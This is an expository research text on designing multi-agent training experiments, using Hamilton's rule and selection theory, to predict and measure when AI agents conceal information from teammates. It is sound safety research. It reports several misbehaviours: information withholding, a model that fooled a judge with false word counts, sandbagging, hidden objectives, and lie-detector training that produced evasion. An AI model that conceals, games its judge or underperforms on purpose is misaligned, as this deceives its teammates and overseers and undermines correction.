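| One league for all teams | 52.9% |
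| Pairs of one A and one B | 52.9% |
| Random pairs | 50.3% |
| Pairs of two As or two Bs | 47.6% |

When both teams in a two-team league are alike, the between-team term is zero and only the loss within teams remains. This is soft selection at the level of leagues rather than teams. Randomly assigning teams to leagues of m removes 1/m of the between-team term on average, which is half for leagues of two and a tenth for leagues of ten. If the program compares individual scores, small leagues can make cooperation decline, because the loss within teams can outweigh what remains of the between-team term. There is no such loss when all members of a team get the same fitness, so small leagues then only slow the spread of cooperation.

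Leagues of similar teams can easily arise by accident. A program may keep the descendants of one successful team on the same machine and rank them only against one another, or it may match teams with similarly rated opponents to make the contests informative. Pooling the scores from all leagues before choosing what to copy restores the full between-team term, but only if the scores are comparable, which they are not when a team's score depends on the strength of its opponents.

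## How would one design and test a training run with this theory?

Unlike the Price equation itself, a forecast can fail, because it relies on costs, benefits and relatedness that a designer measures before training and assumes will hold during it. For concealment, the procedure could be:

1. Choose a trait, such as the share of its finds that an agent reports, and a measure of it that doesn't affect anyone's reward.
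2. Run a short pilot to estimate what reporting costs the agent (c), what it brings its teammates (b), how much agents differ in the trait, and how much of that variation lies between teams (R).
3. Calculate whether reporting should rise or fall under each combination of reward sharing, team composition and level of selection.
4. Write down the predictions and the results that would count against them.
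5. Train, include some runs without selection, and compare.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but apparently not the full sequence. Waibel and colleagues compared Hamilton's rule with evolved behaviour in 25 conditions, but they set b and c themselves. Poultry breeders estimated their inputs from data and then checked their forecasts, but those forecasts were about survival and weight, not information.

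The closest test for concealment is the game in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026). One option in each agent's task is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so, that agent gives up a fee k and a local reward of 0.35. If the partner always does its part and the team earns 1 for success, informing the partner increases the agent's total reward when its share of the team reward exceeds 0.35 + k. With a fee of 0.10, the threshold is 45%.

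Across nine fees, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched from silence to informing at shares that were, on average, within 0.013 to 0.030 of the predicted share. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 informed more than half the time at every setting. Fable informed in 97.9% of the decisions where informing lowered its payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. The models saw the payoffs only in their prompts and weren't trained on them, so the experiment tests whether models follow a stated incentive, not whether training on that incentive would change them.

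### Measuring what an agent conceals

An agent's silence is concealment only if the agent knew something, so the test needs a record of what each agent has seen. In a simulated foraging task, the program's log provides that record. Openness can then be measured by the share of useful finds that an agent reports correctly, counting a false location as no report.

An agent can get around this measure by not looking for information, because it then has nothing to hide. Malenfant therefore separately counts how often agents acquire information, pass it on and use it. When a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to imitate scripted cooperation, it acquired information in 74.5% of cases instead of 0.4%, but the rate of successful transfer reached only 6.0%.

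It is harder to establish what language models know, since they can be wrong without lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, and finds that larger models are more accurate but no more honest. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, show that many models trained to lie for research do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Lie detectors also miss information withheld through silence because, as Anthropic notes, they score only assertions. The easiest solution is to give each agent its private facts, so that the designer knows what information the agent has.

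*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the information agents shared about a table of ratings. Each agent saw part of the table, and the team had to pick the option with the highest total. The program calculated how much each reported rating raised the probability that a teammate should assign to the correct option. A rise from 1/4 to 1/2 is worth one bit, so a report that does this for two teammates is worth two bits. Repeating a known rating is worth nothing. Concealment could be measured in the same unit. If everything an agent knows is worth 2 bits to its team and its messages deliver 0.5 bits, it has concealed 1.5 bits.

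Chen and colleagues used the bits as a reward, along with rewards for requesting and using information and a penalty for invented ratings. On seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks, their three small models scored about 3 to 3.6 points higher per task than models rewarded only for the team's result. On one of these tasks, the share of private facts that agents disclosed rose for all three models, from 68.5% to 74.3%, from 24.5% to 33.9% and from 9.9% to 15.3%. But when they classified failures in conversations from three tasks, they found withholding in 18.5% before training and 18.7% after.

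Both results can be right, because they come from different tasks and definitions. A designer who chose between the measures after the run could report either success or failure, so the measure should be fixed in advance, along with the predictions. The disclosure rates also compare models before and after training with the full reward, so they don't show what a team reward alone would have done.

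A measure that becomes a reward can no longer serve as an independent test. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, rank episodes of the Harvest game by group measures such as equality and peace, then train a model to turn the rankings into individual rewards. These rewards can steer a team, but a good equality score afterwards shows only that the agents learned what they were rewarded for. The risk is greater with honesty. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) finds that training against a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion. The training produced honesty when the detector caught a high proportion of lies, the training examples did not come from the model's current policy, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

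### Estimating cost and benefit

The designer can keep easier arenas from distorting the estimates by running the same episode twice with the same random events, making one agent report in one run and keep quiet in the other. Reporting changes that agent's score by −c and its teammates' total by b.

Difference rewards use the same comparison to train agents. If G is the team's total reward, agent i receives

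Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions, except that i takes a default action)

If silence is the default, a report earns b − c, which corresponds to the breeders' total breeding value. The team's average would rise by only (b − c)/n. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, equal credit gives a decisive message the same weight as routine chatter.

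*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that difference rewards require either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and that choosing the default action can be awkward. In the password game from the last section, two agents that both reveal their halves earn a total of 4. If either had kept quiet, the total would have been −1, so each receives a difference reward of 5. An agent that reveals alone receives a difference reward of −1. Difference rewards therefore reinforce cooperation in a pair that already cooperates, but give neither agent a reason to start.

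Shapley values handle such cases more evenly by averaging an agent's contribution over every subset of its teammates. However, in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents have 1,024 subsets and 20 have over a million, whereas difference rewards need one extra replay per agent. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the idea to teams of language models by measuring how the result changes when one agent is removed.

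### Predictions for a foraging task

Suppose teams of four agents forage for food, and each agent sometimes finds a patch that the others cannot see. It can broadcast the location in a fixed format or keep quiet. Its score is the amount of food it eats. In an invented pilot, an agent that reports its finds eats 1 unit less per episode than one that keeps quiet, and its three teammates together eat 2.4 units more, so c is 1 and b is 2.4.

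The designer wants to compare teams of four strangers, two pairs of clones, and four clones. For these teams, r is 0, 1/3 and 1, and R is 1/4, 1/2 and 1. With two levels of reward sharing (s = 0 and s = 0.5) and two levels of selection, there are 12 conditions. If the program copies individual agents in proportion to their scores, the share of agents that report changes in one generation by

(Var(z) / w̄) × [(1 − s)(rb − c) + sR(b − c)]

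The first part in the square brackets is Hamilton's rule applied to the reward that agents keep, and the rest is the effect of the reward they share. Team selection corresponds to s = 1, whatever the agents share. If half the agents report and the mean score is 10, the predictions in percentage points per generation are:

| Team | Individual selection, no sharing | Individual selection, half shared | Team selection |
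|---|---|---|---|
| Four strangers | −2.5 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| Two pairs of clones | −0.5 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| Four clones | +3.5 | +3.5 | +3.5 |

Almost anyone would guess that sharing and relatedness encourage reporting, so the theory is better tested by two less obvious predictions. It predicts that sharing half the reward reverses the trend for pairs of clones but not for strangers, and that it makes no difference to clones or under team selection.

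Gradient learners provide another test. Under the ordinary update their relatedness is zero even if they share a network, so the signs in the top row should apply to every kind of team. If half the reward is shared and teammates cannot respond to silence later in the episode, four clones should therefore evolve to report but learn to keep quiet when trained by policy gradient. Gradient learners should start to report only when s exceeds 0.74.

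The pilot must be precise enough to get the sign of the expression in square brackets right. For pairs of clones, that expression is −0.20 without sharing and +0.25 with half the reward shared. If the differences between paired replays have a standard deviation of 1 for the reporting agent and 2 for its teammates' total, 400 pairs give standard errors of 0.05 for c and 0.10 for b. Both values of the expression are then more than three standard errors from zero.

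The designer should repeat the pilot with few and with many reporting teammates, because b and c may depend on what the teammates do. The speed of change also depends on how much agents differ in how often they report. The table assumes that each agent either always reports or never does. If all agents instead report about half their finds, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the variance is 0.01 instead of 0.25 and every trend is 25 times slower.

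### Controls, runs and team size

In the control runs, the program picks parents at random. Mutation alone might reduce reporting, for example by damaging the part of a network that sends messages. If reporting fell by 0.7 points per generation in the control, the expected change for pairs of clones with half the reward shared would drop from +0.6 to −0.1. The designer should therefore predict the difference between each condition and a control with the same team composition.

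Chance also changes the share of agents that report, and its effect is larger when teammates are clones. A population of 400 agents contains 400 different policies if all are strangers, 200 if they come in pairs of clones, and 100 if they form teams of four clones. Random copying alone then shifts the share by about 2.5, 3.5 or 5 percentage points per generation, respectively, and luck in the scores adds to this.

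If each run lasts 20 generations and the designer wants the predicted change to be three times its standard error, one run is enough for strangers without sharing. Pairs of clones need 23 runs without sharing and 15 with half the reward shared. Comparing them with an equal number of control runs doubles these figures, because the controls also vary by chance. Agents and generations within a run do not count as separate evidence, because they share ancestors.

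Dividing 400 agents into larger teams leaves fewer teams. The next table applies the same standard to team selection, again without controls.

| Team size | Number of teams | Typical error in the variance between teams | Runs needed, strangers | Runs needed, clones | Runs needed, strangers, if each teammate gains 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 14% | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 50 | 20% | 15 | 2 | 2 |
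| 20 | 20 | 32% | 92 | 5 | 1 |

The columns for strangers and clones assume that a report is worth a total of 2.4 to the team, whatever the team's size, as when a patch holds a fixed amount of food. Under this assumption, small teams are much better for strangers. If a report is instead worth 0.8 to every teammate, its total value grows with the team, so larger teams need fewer runs, but the designer has fewer teams to estimate R from.

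After training, the designer should stop all learning and put agents from different runs on the same team. Without the fixed message format, a failure to understand a stranger's signals could look like concealment. Agents that cannot tell strangers from their usual teammates should report as often as before, at least until the strangers' behaviour changes what they see. An immediate drop in reporting would suggest that the agents can tell the difference.

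### When reporting stops being useful

If a prediction fails, the designer should measure b and c again in the trained population. Malenfant found a case where training probably changed b. In the main version of the game, the option that looked best was always the unsafe one, though the prompts did not mention this. Malenfant then used GEPA, in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions in response to its scores. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which it paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Its new instructions were to avoid the best-looking option and take the next one.

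When Malenfant removed the link between appearance and safety, success fell to 12.5%, and when the worst-looking option became the unsafe one, success fell to zero. With the original instructions, Muse succeeded 89.1% of the time in the first version and 100% in the second. In Hamilton's terms, b had fallen to zero, because an agent that can guess the answer gains nothing from being told. A forecast based on the pilot's b would have been wrong, and someone who watched only the team's score would have thought the agents had learned to inform each other.

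Malenfant's remedy, called CREDIT, resembles a strict difference reward. It creates episodes that look identical but have different unsafe options, and replays each with and without buying information. Buying earns credit only if it improves the result in all of them. With this method, Muse acquired the information, passed it on and succeeded every time in all three versions of the game. The smaller OLMo-7B acquired information 99% of the time, but its teams succeeded only 42% of the time in the main version because messages often failed to arrive correctly or partners ignored them.

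CREDIT rewrites prompts rather than training weights. It also led Claude Opus 4.8 to pay for information even when that information was useless. When the worst-looking option was unsafe, replays without the purchase always did at least as well.

### Rewarding disclosure separately

A designer can also leave the task reward unchanged and add a separate reward for agents that report honestly on their work afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes this method for a single model. After GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, it writes a second output, called a confession, that lists the requirements the answer should have met and whether it met them. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

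In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. As worded, this is a share of all responses, so if the model misbehaved in 20% of them, it would have hidden about a fifth of its violations. The method gives the model no reason to behave better, because it can cheat, confess and collect both rewards. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to find bad behaviour rather than prevent it.

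One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after the sentences in its answers, but it came to admit this in its confessions nearly every time. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same judge could produce both results. If a lie gets past the judge half the time, honesty gets more reward as soon as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, and a specific admission is easy to check. The argument is weaker when an agent falsely says it found nothing, because the judge then has nothing to check unless it can see the simulator's log.

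Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training mainly made it more likely to admit failing an objective instead of saying it was unsure. That could reflect more thorough reporting as much as greater honesty. On a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, confessions seemed to get worse, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain why. In many cases, a monitor that read the model's reasoning did better than one that read its confessions. A model may also confess honestly to whatever the designer asks about and leave out everything else.

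Other methods teach disclosure from examples. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. The trained models also admitted to hidden objectives when questioned. This questioning detected the objectives with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 means no misses or false alarms), compared with 0 for the untrained model. Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that, as a side effect, the models make more factual mistakes on questions like those in the training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids such effects by putting honest reporting in a separate set of weights that is switched off while the model does its main task.

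None of these methods has been tested on teams that learn to withhold information from one another. In a team version of confessions, the designer could ask each agent privately after every episode what it found and whom it told, then score the answer against the log. The designer would need to apply this reward only to the answer, which gradient training allows. Evolutionary training copies the whole policy, including its behavior during the task, so if the reward were added to fitness, a policy that concealed its finds and then confessed could still spread. Because agents would be rewarded for their answers, the designer would still have to measure concealment from the log.
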